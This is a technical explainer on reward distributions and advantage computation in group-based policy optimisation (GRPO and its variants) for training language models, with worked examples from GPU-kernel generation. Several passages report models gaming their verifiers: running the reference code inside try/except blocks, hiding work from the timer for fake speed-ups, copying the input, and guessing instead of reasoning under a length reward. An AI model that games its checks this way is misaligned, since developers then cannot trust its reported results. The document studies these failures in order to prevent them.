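# Reward distributions and variance in group-based policy optimisation for language models

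## How group-based policy optimisation turns rewards into updates

Group-based policy optimisation is a family of reinforcement learning methods for training large language models. The model answers the same prompt several times, a program or a second model scores each answer, and the training algorithm then makes the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse-scoring ones less probable. The best-known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024. Developers apply it after a model's initial training on text, mostly to improve the model's performance on tasks whose results a machine can check, such as mathematics and programming. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) describe such methods as common in training reasoning models and fit ten published versions into one general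 formula.

All these methods use an answer's score only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores 0.6 becomes more probable if the others scored 0.2, and less probable if they scored 0.9. What the model learns from a prompt therefore depends on how the scores are distributed.

The model being trained is called the *policy* because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A *rollout* is one sampled answer, or one whole trajectory when the model uses tools over many turns. The *verifier* is the program or model that checks a rollout and assigns its *reward*, a single number. The rollouts for one prompt form a *group* of size G.

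### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of prompts, and the model writes G rollouts for each prompt. It samples each rollout one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from its own probabilities, so the rollouts usually differ. The verifier scores them, giving rewards r₁, …, r_G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the repeated answers as measurements of the model's current uncertainty about the prompt. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, the model has no contrast between success and failure to learn from.

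The algorithm next computes the group's mean reward μ and its standard deviation σ, and gives rollout i the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where σ = √( [(r₁ − μ)² + … + (r_G − μ)²] / G ).

This is the *standardised advantage*, the number of standard deviations by which the rollout's reward is above (positive) or below (negative) the group's average. When all G rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing. Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero in that case.

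Every token of a rollout receives the rollout's advantage. GRPO then adjusts the model's parameters so as to increase

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ,

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability that the current model gives to token t divided by the probability that the same token had when the model sampled it. The ratio starts at 1. With a positive advantage the sum grows as the token becomes more probable, and with a negative advantage it grows as the token becomes less probable. Clipping cancels the gain from pushing the ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, so that one batch of rollouts cannot move the model too far. The KL penalty subtracts a term that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a fixed reference copy, and several later methods leave it out.

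The verifier scores each response as a whole, so a correct proof that contains a clumsy detour has the detour reinforced too. Only comparison across rollouts can correct this. If all the rollouts in a group open with the same sentence, the upward and downward pushes on that sentence cancel because the group's advantages sum to zero, and the update acts on the places where the rollouts differ. Fontana and colleagues point out that the cancellation is exact only if tokens in all rollouts carry equal weight. Dividing by the rollout length |oᵢ| makes it inexact, because a token in a short rollout then counts for more than one in a long rollout.

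Before the first parameter change, all the ratios equal 1, so the zero sum makes the quantity above exactly zero for every group, whether the model passes one time in ten or nine times in ten. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the loss (the same quantity with its sign reversed) is no guide to progress, which has to be read from the rewards instead.

### A group of eight by hand

If three of eight rollouts pass and five fail, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. Each pass is 0.625 above the mean and each fail is 0.375 below it. The squared distances are 0.391 (three times) and 0.141 (five times), which add up to 1.875. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.234, and its square root is the standard deviation, σ = 0.484.

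A pass therefore has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and a fail has an advantage of −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. The advantages of the three passes and five fails sum to zero. Each pass gets more weight in the update than each fail because passes were rarer.

Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation. In this example, that raises σ to 0.518 and shrinks both advantages by about 6 per cent, to +1.21 and −0.72. If the verifier gives 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, the mean becomes −0.25 and σ becomes 0.968, but the advantages are still +1.29 and −0.77. Standardising removes the unit and zero point of the reward scale, so with pass/fail rewards a harsher penalty for failure does not change the advantages. With more than two reward levels, the spacing between them matters, and one extreme reward shifts μ and σ for the whole group.

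### Origin and variants

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced GRPO to reduce the resources needed for training. The standard method at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect from each point in an answer, and computes the advantage from that prediction. This network is typically about as large as the language model being trained. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO replaces the network's prediction with the average reward of the group. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question and made one update after each round of sampling. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a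 set of competition problems.

Their rewards came from a reward model, a network trained to score answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observes that rule-based verifiers have since become typical for reasoning tasks. The paper also introduces Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that drops the divisions by length and by σ and keeps the *centred advantage*, rᵢ − μ. This is close to the advantage used in an older method, leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each rollout with the mean of the others only. In the group above, each passing rollout is compared with seven others, two of which passed, so its leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 2/7 = 0.714. Bay and Yearick prove that the leave-one-out advantage is always G/(G − 1) times the centred advantage, here 8/7 of 0.625.

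*DAPO* (ByteDance and Tsinghua University, 2025) keeps the standardised advantage but discards every group in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong. It continues sampling until groups with mixed results fill the batch.

Other variants subtract the group's mean but take the standard deviation over the whole batch. The "with baseline" version of *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) centres each reward on its group's mean, then divides by the standard deviation of all the centred rewards in the batch. The basic version, which can work with one rollout per prompt, takes both the mean and the standard deviation from the batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also combines the group's mean with the batch's standard deviation, in a recipe named Lite PPO. Hu and colleagues count Lite PPO as an adoption of their method, though the printed formulas differ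 in one detail. The Lite PPO formula uses the standard deviation of the raw rewards, which also includes the differences between easy and hard prompts.

The table applies each rule to a batch of three groups of eight rollouts. Three rollouts pass in the first group, one in the second and none in the third. Each cell shows the advantage of a passing rollout, followed by that of a failing one.

| Method | Advantage | 3 of 8 pass | 1 of 8 passes | 0 of 8 pass |
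|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | centred, divided by the group's σ | +1.29 / −0.77 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | centred only | +0.63 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 | 0 |
| DAPO | as GRPO | +1.29 / −0.77 | +2.65 / −0.38 | group discarded and replaced |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | centred, divided by the batch deviation of centred rewards | +1.85 / −1.11 | +2.58 / −0.37 | 0 |
| Lite PPO | centred, divided by the batch deviation of raw rewards | +1.68 / −1.01 | +2.35 / −0.34 | 0 |

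The meaningful comparison is along the rows, because a factor common to all the groups acts much like a change of learning rate. The lone pass in the second group weighs about twice as much as a pass in the first under GRPO, and 1.4 times as much under Dr. GRPO and both batch-deviation methods. The batch-deviation methods divide every group in the batch by the same number, so within a single batch they distribute weight between prompts exactly as Dr. GRPO does. They differ from it in the overall size of the step, which changes from batch to batch with the deviation. Researchers disagree about whether dividing by the group's own σ helps or harms.

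The same method name can refer to different formulas. In the comparison by Fontana and colleagues, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation in DeepSeek's R1 model but not in the company's later V3.2 model. Anyone judging a run has to check which advantage the code computes.

### Group, batch and run

"Reward distribution" can refer to three different collections of numbers, and a statement that is true of one may be false of another.

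The group is the smallest set of rewards, containing the G rewards for one prompt at one moment. All the methods in the table subtract a mean computed from the group. The spread of the group's rewards, the *within-group variance*, determines whether the prompt produces any update. A group whose rewards are all equal is a *zero-variance group*.

The batch contains the rewards for all the prompts in one round of sampling. The DAPO experiments used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rewards per round, and the Lite PPO experiments used 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 1,024 rewards. Dashboards usually summarise rewards at the batch level, but the spread of a batch combines differences in reward among rollouts for the same prompt with differences between prompts. When groups are the same size, the variance of the batch equals the average within-group variance plus the variance of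 the group means. For the batch in the table, that is 0.115 + 0.024 = 0.139.

The second component, variance between groups, can be much larger than the first, variance within groups. In a batch of two groups, one with eight passes and the other with eight fails, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest that pass/fail rewards allow, but every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from this batch, even though a histogram of its rewards shows an even mix of passes and fails.

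Over the course of a run, the reward distribution shifts because the model changes. The same prompt may produce a group of only fails early on, a mixed group later and a group of only passes towards the end. In the DAPO experiments, the share of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training. In the Lite PPO experiments, Liu and colleagues saw the standard deviation of the rewards fall quickly on easy problems and stay comparatively high on hard ones. The reward model can change too. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative form of GRPO that retrains it during the run, after which a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing as before. A rising average reward therefore shows that the model scores higher with the current verifier, but not necessarily that its answers have improved.

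### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The *true reward* is the quality that the developers want, such as a sound solution or a program that does its job. A verifier can rarely measure this directly, so it checks something related, such as whether the final number matches the answer key or whether the program passes a set of tests. The resulting score is the *proxy reward*, and only this score is used to compute the advantage. The proxy can differ from the true reward even when the model isn't exploiting it. For example, Liu and colleagues reduced the number of true-or-false questions in their training data because, with only two possible answers, faulty reasoning too often arrived at the right one.

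Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the more serious case, reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. They call a proxy *unhackable* if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, restate the idea for language models. A proxy is hackable if one policy has a higher average proxy reward but a lower average true reward than another, where the two policies might be checkpoints of the same run. The definition concerns averages over prompts and rollouts, so a single wrong answer that the verifier accepts does not meet it.

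An experiment by Li and colleagues shows such a reversal. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one point for a correct answer and one point for staying under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, a model trained for correctness alone worked through 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4. The model trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote eight tokens, giving a wrong answer, 1, with no reasoning. Each response earns one point, the first for correctness and the second for length. But a bare guess always earns the length point, while reasoning sometimes fails to reach the right answer, so the guessing policy has the higher average proxy reward even though it is less often correct.

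Skalse and colleagues also proved that a proxy can be unhackable across all policies that choose their outputs at random, as language models do, only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. The condition is less demanding for a finite set of policies, where useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist. A training run passes through a finite series of checkpoints, so a proxy that is hackable in principle may do no harm in a particular run. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues find unhackability too restrictive a condition. They want a definition that first settles which scores count as proxies, then sets a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

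Neither definition can be applied directly to a log, because logs rarely contain the true reward. For logs, it is more useful to define reward hacking loosely, as raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. This includes a model that learns to collect unearned reward without getting worse at its task.

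## How rewards come to be mostly penalties with a few extremes

Developers can predict much of a run's reward distribution before training starts. The reward function determines which values can occur, and a small sample from the untrained model shows how often most of them will occur. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora et al., 2026) treats the policy as a generative model of rewards. If the verifier always gives the same rollout the same score, all the randomness in the rewards comes from the policy's sampling.

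The main example here is writing GPU kernels, which produces both heavy penalties and very large rewards. A kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). The model usually receives a working reference implementation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write a faster replacement in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, or in a similar language. The verifier compiles the replacement, compares its outputs with the reference's, and times both. The *speed-up* is the reference's running time divided by the replacement's, so 2× means half the time.

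### Spikes and a graded part

Most reward functions for this task put gates in front of the timing. A rollout that fails a gate gets a penalty, and only a rollout that passes every gate gets a reward that depends on its speed. Let p₁ be the share of rollouts that pass the first gate, p₂ the share of those that also pass the second, and so on up to gate m. The reward is then

- the penalty for gate j, with probability p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁ × (1 − pⱼ);
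- a draw from the graded part, with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m.

A histogram of this mixture has a spike at each penalty value and a spread of values for the rollouts that passed. Suppose that 90 per cent of rollouts have an acceptable format, 60 per cent of those compile, and 40 per cent of those that compile give the right outputs. Then 10 per cent stop at the first gate, 36 per cent at the second and 32 per cent at the third, and the remaining 22 per cent reach the graded part. Almost four rollouts in five are penalised, even though no single gate is very severe.

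The penalty values are in the reward code, and a few hundred rollouts give rough estimates of the pass rates. The upper end of the graded part is much harder to predict because few early rollouts reach it.

### Four reward rules for the same kernels

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, to write CUDA kernels. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed-up. Code that doesn't compile, crashes or gives wrong outputs scores 0. So does any kernel that contains PyTorch's ready-made operators or the Python keywords *try*, *except* or *pass*, because the model had used them to run the reference implementation instead of its own kernel. All the penalties therefore fall in a single spike at 0, which includes many kernels that needed only a syntax fix to work.

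Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, give different penalties for different kinds of failure. A program that doesn't compile gets −3. One that compiles but fails some tests gets −2 times the share of tests it failed. A correct program gets the base-2 logarithm of its speed-up, limited to the range from −0.5 to 4, minus a small penalty if its running time is erratic.

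Two other rules fall between these. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct kernel a reward of 1 plus its speed-up, with the speed-up capped at 3. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) adds 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correctness and up to 1.5 for speed. The table applies all four rules to the same seven rollouts. It leaves out the erratic-timing penalty and, in the *AMDKernelVault* column, counts no speed bonus below 1×.

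| Rollout | Baronio and colleagues | Liu, Xu and colleagues | *AMDKernelVault* | Mahmud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Passes 1 of 5 tests | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Passes 4 of 5 tests | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correct, 0.5× | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Correct, 1× | 1.3 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Correct, 2× | 2.3 | 3 | 1.78 | 1 |
| Correct, 16× | 16.3 | 4 | 2.9 | 4 |

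Only the first rule gives the fastest kernel a reward far outside the range of the others. In the last column, the modes overlap. A correct program at half the reference's speed scores −0.5, slightly lower than a faulty program that passes four of five tests, so a rollout with a negative reward may still have passed every gate.

Mahmud and colleagues spread out the spikes in the reward distribution further by adding a second score to every candidate. A small network computes this score from features of the code, such as its memory access pattern, without running the program. Two programs that both fail to compile can therefore get different rewards, and a group in which nothing compiles still produces an update.

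Training over several turns has a similar effect. In the final Kevin run, the model revised each kernel up to three times after seeing the test results. Each attempt's reward was its own score plus a discounted sum of the later scores, with a discount factor of 0.4. A failed attempt followed only by a correct kernel that scores 1.3 therefore receives 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. An attempt gets exactly 0 only if it and every later attempt fail.

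Researchers disagree about partial credit. *AMDKernelVault* defends it for kernels that compile but give wrong outputs, arguing that successes are very rare in this kind of training. Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding compilation and execution but stopped because the model began to produce kernels that compiled but weren't correct. Partial credit adds a spike to the reward distribution that gives the model something to learn from early on, but the spike is also an easier target than the graded part.

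### What models score before training on the task

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how four general-purpose models, not trained on the task, did on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch workloads. The score is the speed-up, or 0 for a failure.

| Model | Tasks solved | Faster than 1.01× | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
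| Llama 3.1-405B | 68 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 3.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 2.96 |
| OpenAI o1 | 141 | 14 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 179 | 18 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 14.4 |

Llama's scores have the shape expected from the mixture. Failures make up 73 per cent of them, so the median is 0. Dividing the total score by the 68 solved tasks gives an average speed-up of about 0.85, so a typical correct kernel was slower than the code it replaced. Only five kernels beat the reference by more than one per cent, and the best scored almost fourteen times the overall mean.

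These results come from 250 different tasks, though, not from one training group. A group may consist entirely of zeros on a hard task and contain none on an easy one. Baronio and colleagues ran Kevin's base model on 100 tasks, with 16 trajectories of eight attempts on each, and 11 per cent of the trajectories contained a correct kernel. If every task had had that success rate, all 16 trajectories would have failed on about 15 per cent of the tasks (0.89¹⁶), but they all failed on 44 per cent. Forecasting the reward distribution therefore requires pass rates for individual prompts, because the average rate understates the number of groups in which every rollout fails.

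### Where the extreme rewards come from

Speed-up is a ratio that can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit. A kernel that takes ten times as long as the reference scores 0.1, which is 0.9 below parity, while a kernel that takes a tenth of the time scores 10, which is 9 above it. Even if a model's kernels are slower than the reference as often as they are faster, and by the same factors, the rewards have a long upper tail. The tail is longer when the reference is inefficient. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one, and its reference performs the whole matrix multiplication even though almost all the diagonal matrix's entries are zero. The trained CUDA-L1 model used element-wise operations instead and got a legitimate speed-up of 64×.

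Hard prompts produce extreme rewards on any scale, including pass/fail. When one rollout in a group of 16 passes, its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's mean. *HPO* (2026) describes this as normal under sparse rewards, where only a small fraction of responses lie above the mean. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained maze-solving policies that initially succeeded only 0.01 per cent of the time. At that rate, about one in 625 groups of 16 contains a success.

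In kernel writing, the best solutions are rare because they combine several steps that can each go wrong. Baronio and colleagues follow one trajectory on a three-dimensional convolution. The first attempt reached a speedup of 1.06×, the second failed to compile and the third dropped to 0.61×. The fourth reached 1.19×, and the seventh reached 1.93× after the model set a size in advance so that the compiler could unroll three loops. A model that gets only one attempt would rarely find such a combination.

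Timing noise adds high rewards that do not reflect faster kernels. Li, Wang and colleagues found that running times varied considerably for identical code. They ran each evaluation on a dedicated GPU, randomised the order in which the reference and the candidate ran, and timed each pair for 30 minutes, but they still occasionally measured large, spurious speed-ups. Whenever a speed-up exceeded 3 or was more than twice the previous record, they repeated the measurement on a second GPU and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10 per cent.

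The ratio makes such errors worse, because errors that average out in the running times don't average out in the speed-ups. If a kernel exactly as fast as the reference is timed once at half its true duration and once at one and a half times, the average time is right, but the speed-ups are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. Liu, Xu and colleagues chose their cap of 3 partly to limit the effect of rare timing artefacts, and partly because current models seldom produce genuine speed-ups above 3. *DICE* (2026) leaves speed out of the reward because of the noise, so its rewards have two spikes and no graded part.

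Exploits can also produce enormous rewards. In CUDA-L1, a trick that hid work from the timer yielded an artificial overall speed-up of 18×. Copying the PyTorch reference, by contrast, gives a speed-up of only about 1×, which earns 1.3 under Kevin's rule if no check detects it. That score is ordinary among working kernels but extreme in a group where everything else scores 0. Baronio and colleagues saw this with a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model that could hardly write a correct kernel. They concluded that the hacked kernels were probably the only ones with a positive reward, so that standardisation reinforced them disproportionately.

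A verifier can also turn a suspiciously high reward into a penalty. *MusaCoder* (2026) treats anomalous speed-ups as failures, as it does forbidden operations. This moves the speed-ups from the top of the reward distribution to the bottom, along with any genuine breakthrough that the check wrongly flags.

### Tasks with other reward shapes

The reward distribution looks different when a task has no graded part. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong but well-formed one, and −1 to a degenerate one, defined as having fewer than five tokens or fewer than eight distinct characters. The rewards therefore form at most three spikes, all within a range of 2. If seven rollouts are wrong but well-formed and the eighth is degenerate, the mean is −0.125, so each of the seven wrong answers gets a centred advantage of +0.125 and the update makes it more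 probable.

Learned reward models, such as the one in *DeepSeekMath*, usually have no gates and score every answer on a continuous scale. *Expand and Prune* (2025) found that, in generative models, most rewards within a group clustered near the group's mean. The histogram then has a single peak, and the rollouts are hard to tell apart because their scores are so similar, which is the opposite of the difficulty in kernel writing.

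### The size of the penalty

Once the passing rollouts have different rewards, the size of the penalty affects even the standardised advantages. It sets the distance between the failures and the graded part, and this distance determines how much the differences among the passing rollouts count. When a fraction w of the group fails with the same penalty, the group's variance is

σ² = w(1 − w)d² + (1 − w)s²,

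where d is the distance from the penalty to the average passing reward, and s² is the variance among the passing rollouts.

For example, a group of eight rollouts might contain five that fail to compile and three that are correct, with speed-ups of 1×, 2× and 4×. If correct rollouts are scored by the base-2 logarithm of their speed-up, they score 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the standardised advantages for three sizes of the penalty for failing to compile.

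| Penalty | Each failure | 1× | 2× | 4× | Share of variance from passing or failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.64 | −0.07 | +1.06 | +2.20 | 68% |
| −3 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 | +1.75 | 94% |
| −10 | −0.77 | +1.10 | +1.29 | +1.47 | 99% |

With the small penalty, a correct kernel at the reference's speed falls just below the mean and becomes less probable. With the large penalty, the three correct kernels get almost the same advantage, so the model learns to write kernels that compile but little about speed. With the centred advantage, the gap between the slowest and fastest correct kernels stays at 2, while a larger penalty increases the weight on whether a kernel passes.

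The correctness bonus in Kevin's rule has a similar role, because it moves the graded part away from the spike at 0. When Baronio and colleagues raised the bonus from 0.3 to 1 in small-scale trials, the model concentrated on correctness and explored speed less, and the reward levelled off and eventually fell. The reward also levelled off with no bonus.

### How the shape changes during training

The first large change in a run is usually that more rollouts pass the gates. Kevin's training raised the share of trajectories with a correct kernel from 11 to 46 per cent, and the average speed-up, counting failures as 0, from 0.08 to 0.40. Dividing each average by the corresponding share shows that the average speed-up among successful trajectories rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Most of the fivefold rise in the overall average therefore came from more trajectories passing rather than from faster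 kernels.

New successes also change the make-up of the graded part. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), training raised the rate of correct kernels by 33.3 percentage points, but the geometric mean of the speed-ups rose only from 0.73× to 0.81×, partly because the trained model solved harder tasks, on which it gained little or no speed. The reward also put little weight on speed.

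The rollouts that leave the penalty spike can then collect in a new cluster near a 1× speedup. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising during training, while the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps. The model had learned to rewrite a trivial part of each task and leave the heavy computation to PyTorch. In the code-optimisation experiments of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, GRPO and leave-one-out training went further and collapsed to copying the input. When every rollout in a group is such a copy, they all pass but their rewards have no variance.

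With pass/fail rewards, the extreme advantages switch from positive to negative once most rollouts pass. When 15 of 16 rollouts pass, each pass has a standardised advantage of +0.26, and the single failure has −3.87. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports this pattern in advantages pooled over many prompts. As accuracy improves, more advantages cluster near zero, while failures become fewer and their advantages more negative.

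## What one extreme reward does to the rest of its group

The lone successes and failures in the earlier examples had standardised advantages of 2.65 in magnitude in a group of eight and 3.87 in a group of 16. These are the largest possible for groups of those sizes, however extreme the reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore limits how strongly an extreme reward can reinforce its own rollout. The extreme reward still affects the other rollouts' advantages, because it changes the mean and standard deviation used to calculate them.

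### The largest possible advantage

Standardised advantages sum to zero, and their squares sum to G, because each advantage is a distance from the mean divided by the root of the average squared distance. If one rollout has advantage a, the other G − 1 advantages must add up to −a. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so it is at least a²/(G − 1). All the squares together make G, which gives

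a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, and therefore |a| ≤ √(G − 1).

A rollout reaches this limit exactly when all the others have the same reward. The limit is 1.73 for a group of four, 2.65 for eight, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64, which is the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation has a slightly lower limit of (G − 1)/√G, which is 2.47 for eight and 3.75 for 16.

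With pass/fail rewards, the advantages in a group of size G depend only on the number of passes, k. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. A pass lies (G − k)/G above the mean, so its advantage is √((G − k)/k), and a fail's is −√(k/(G − k)). When only one response passes, its advantage is √(G − 1), the largest value possible. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, derive the same formula and point out that clipping hardly reduces this weight, because it limits the probability ratio and not the advantage.

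The formula gives a lucky guess the same weight as a reasoned answer. In the mathematics training set that Wang, Basu and colleagues examined, 24 per cent of the problems have a whole number from −10 to 10 as their answer, and a random guess from that range is right 4.8 per cent of the time. On these problems, a model that only guessed would get exactly one correct answer in about 37 per cent of its groups of 16, and that answer would receive an advantage of 3.87.

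The evidence that this weighting does harm is weak. A small model trained with a fixed weight for every pass averaged 36.6 per cent on eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.2 per cent with GRPO. But DAPO, which uses GRPO's advantage, reached 36.3 per cent in the same comparison, and Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, reached 34.2 per cent.

Even a tiny reward reaches the limit on advantage if the other rewards in its group are all equal. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, books and music, using replies posted to real requests. In one version, the reward for a recommended title was the share of respondents who had named it. If 40 people replied, a title named by one person earned 0.025 and a title named by everyone earned 1. Either title received the same advantage when the other seven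 lists in the group scored zero at the same position.

One run with this reward diverged. Its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model, trained with an added control on list length, did not diverge, so Li, Jiang and colleagues treat the amplification as a worst case.

### One reward grows while the others stay fixed

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, work out what happens when one reward in a group, rⱼ, increases by an amount Δ. The mean rises by Δ/G, and the variance becomes

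σ² + 2Δ(rⱼ − μ)/G + (G − 1)Δ²/G².

For a large Δ the last term outweighs the other two, so the standard deviation approaches Δ√(G − 1)/G and grows in proportion to Δ. The advantages then follow from the distances to the new mean:

- The extreme rollout is about Δ(G − 1)/G above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation gives √(G − 1).
- Every other rollout is about Δ/G below the mean, which gives −1/√(G − 1).
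- The difference in reward between any two of the other rollouts hasn't changed, but the standard deviation that divides it keeps growing. The difference between their advantages therefore tends to zero.

As the extreme reward grows, the group's advantages approach those of a pass/fail group in which only the extreme rollout passed. In the limit, the update no longer distinguishes good solutions from failures among the other rollouts.

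### A worked group of eight

Suppose six of eight rollouts fail and get a reward of −1, one is a sound solution and gets 1.2, and the last gets 1.5. The table shows the standardised advantages as the last reward increases and the other seven stay the same.

| Last reward | Mean | Standard deviation | Each failure | Sound solution | Last rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.41 | 1.02 | −0.58 | +1.58 | +1.87 |
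| 12 | 0.90 | 4.26 | −0.45 | +0.07 | +2.61 |
| 14.4 | 1.20 | 5.04 | −0.44 | 0 | +2.62 |
| 100 | 11.90 | 33.31 | −0.39 | −0.32 | +2.65 |
| No limit | | | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

When the last rollout's reward is 12, the sound solution is barely reinforced. At 100, the update lowers the solution's probability almost as strongly as it lowers that of the failures. The last rollout's advantage has grown by less than half, so a log that records only the largest advantages would barely show the change.

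The sound solution's reward starts 1.61 above the group mean. Raising the last reward raises the mean by one-eighth as much, so the mean reaches the sound solution's reward when the last reward rises by 8 × 1.61 = 12.9, from 1.5 to 14.4. Rewards this large can occur in practice. Under the uncapped rule that Baronio and colleagues used for GPU kernels, a kernel 16 times as fast as the reference scores 16.3.

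Larger groups make the reversal harder. If the group had 16 rollouts, with 12 failures, two sound solutions and one reward of 1.5, the remaining reward would have to exceed 27.3. But a group twice as large is also about twice as likely to contain a rare extreme.

*GDEPO* (2026) proves that the same reversal can happen when the total reward combines correctness with auxiliary scores. A correct rollout with poor auxiliary scores can have a total reward below the group's average, which makes its advantage negative.

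Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on where the extreme reward came from. If the model really can produce a solution worth 100 once in eight attempts, its average reward is 11.9, and a solution worth 1.2 is well below average. Maximising the average reward then means producing fewer solutions worth 1.2. If the 100 comes from a timing error or a hack, the advantages are the same, but the update discourages legitimate solutions for no benefit.

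Reducing the extreme rollout's weight after standardisation doesn't correct the other rollouts' advantages. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a group in which one rollout has a large reward and all the others score 0. If the algorithm standardises first and then multiplies the suspicious rollout's advantage by a small number, every other rollout still has an advantage of −1/√(G − 1). In the group of eight above, removing the rollout with a reward of 100 after standardisation would leave seven negative advantages and no positive one. To correct the whole group, the algorithm has to reduce the extreme reward's effect on the mean and standard deviation.

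### How much contrast remains

Li, Tian and colleagues measured how much one extreme reward shrinks the differences among the other rollouts' advantages. They took 5,000 saved groups of 16 rollouts, which a reward model had scored during mathematics training, and shifted one reward at a time, up or down. A shift of four standard deviations left 14.5 per cent of the original differences, and a shift of 16 left 3.6 per cent.

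The unit of shift in this test was the standard deviation of all the saved rewards, 1.165. The typical standard deviation within a group was only about 0.165, so a shift of four units was about 28 times a typical group's spread. Someone judging a run from a histogram of the whole batch could easily overlook a reward that dominated its group this way.

The variance formula gives the same result without an experiment. If the shifted reward started at the group's mean and moved by x within-group standard deviations, the fraction of contrast left is

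1 / √(1 + (G − 1)x²/G²).

For x = 28.3 and G = 16, this is 0.145, which matches the measured value. The contrast falls by half at x = 7.2 in a group of 16 and at x = 5.2 in a group of eight. The experiment altered stored rewards without retraining a model, so it shows how the update changes but not how much worse the resulting model would be.

### Without the division

The centred advantage has the same sign as the standardised advantage, so the sound solution's advantage still turns negative once the last reward exceeds 14.4.

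| Last reward | Each failure | Sound solution | Last rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.59 | +1.61 | +1.91 |
| 12 | −1.90 | +0.30 | +11.10 |
| 100 | −12.90 | −10.70 | +88.10 |

The reversal is easy to see with the leave-one-out advantage, which always has the same sign as the centred one. In the last row, it subtracts the average of the seven other rewards, 13.4, from the sound solution's 1.2.

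Centring keeps the gap between the sound solution and the failures at 2.2, but all seven advantages are now strongly negative, and the extreme reward enters the update at its full size. The absolute advantages in the last row's group sum to 176, as much as in 25 groups like the first row's, so one mismeasured rollout can outweigh the evidence from many other prompts.

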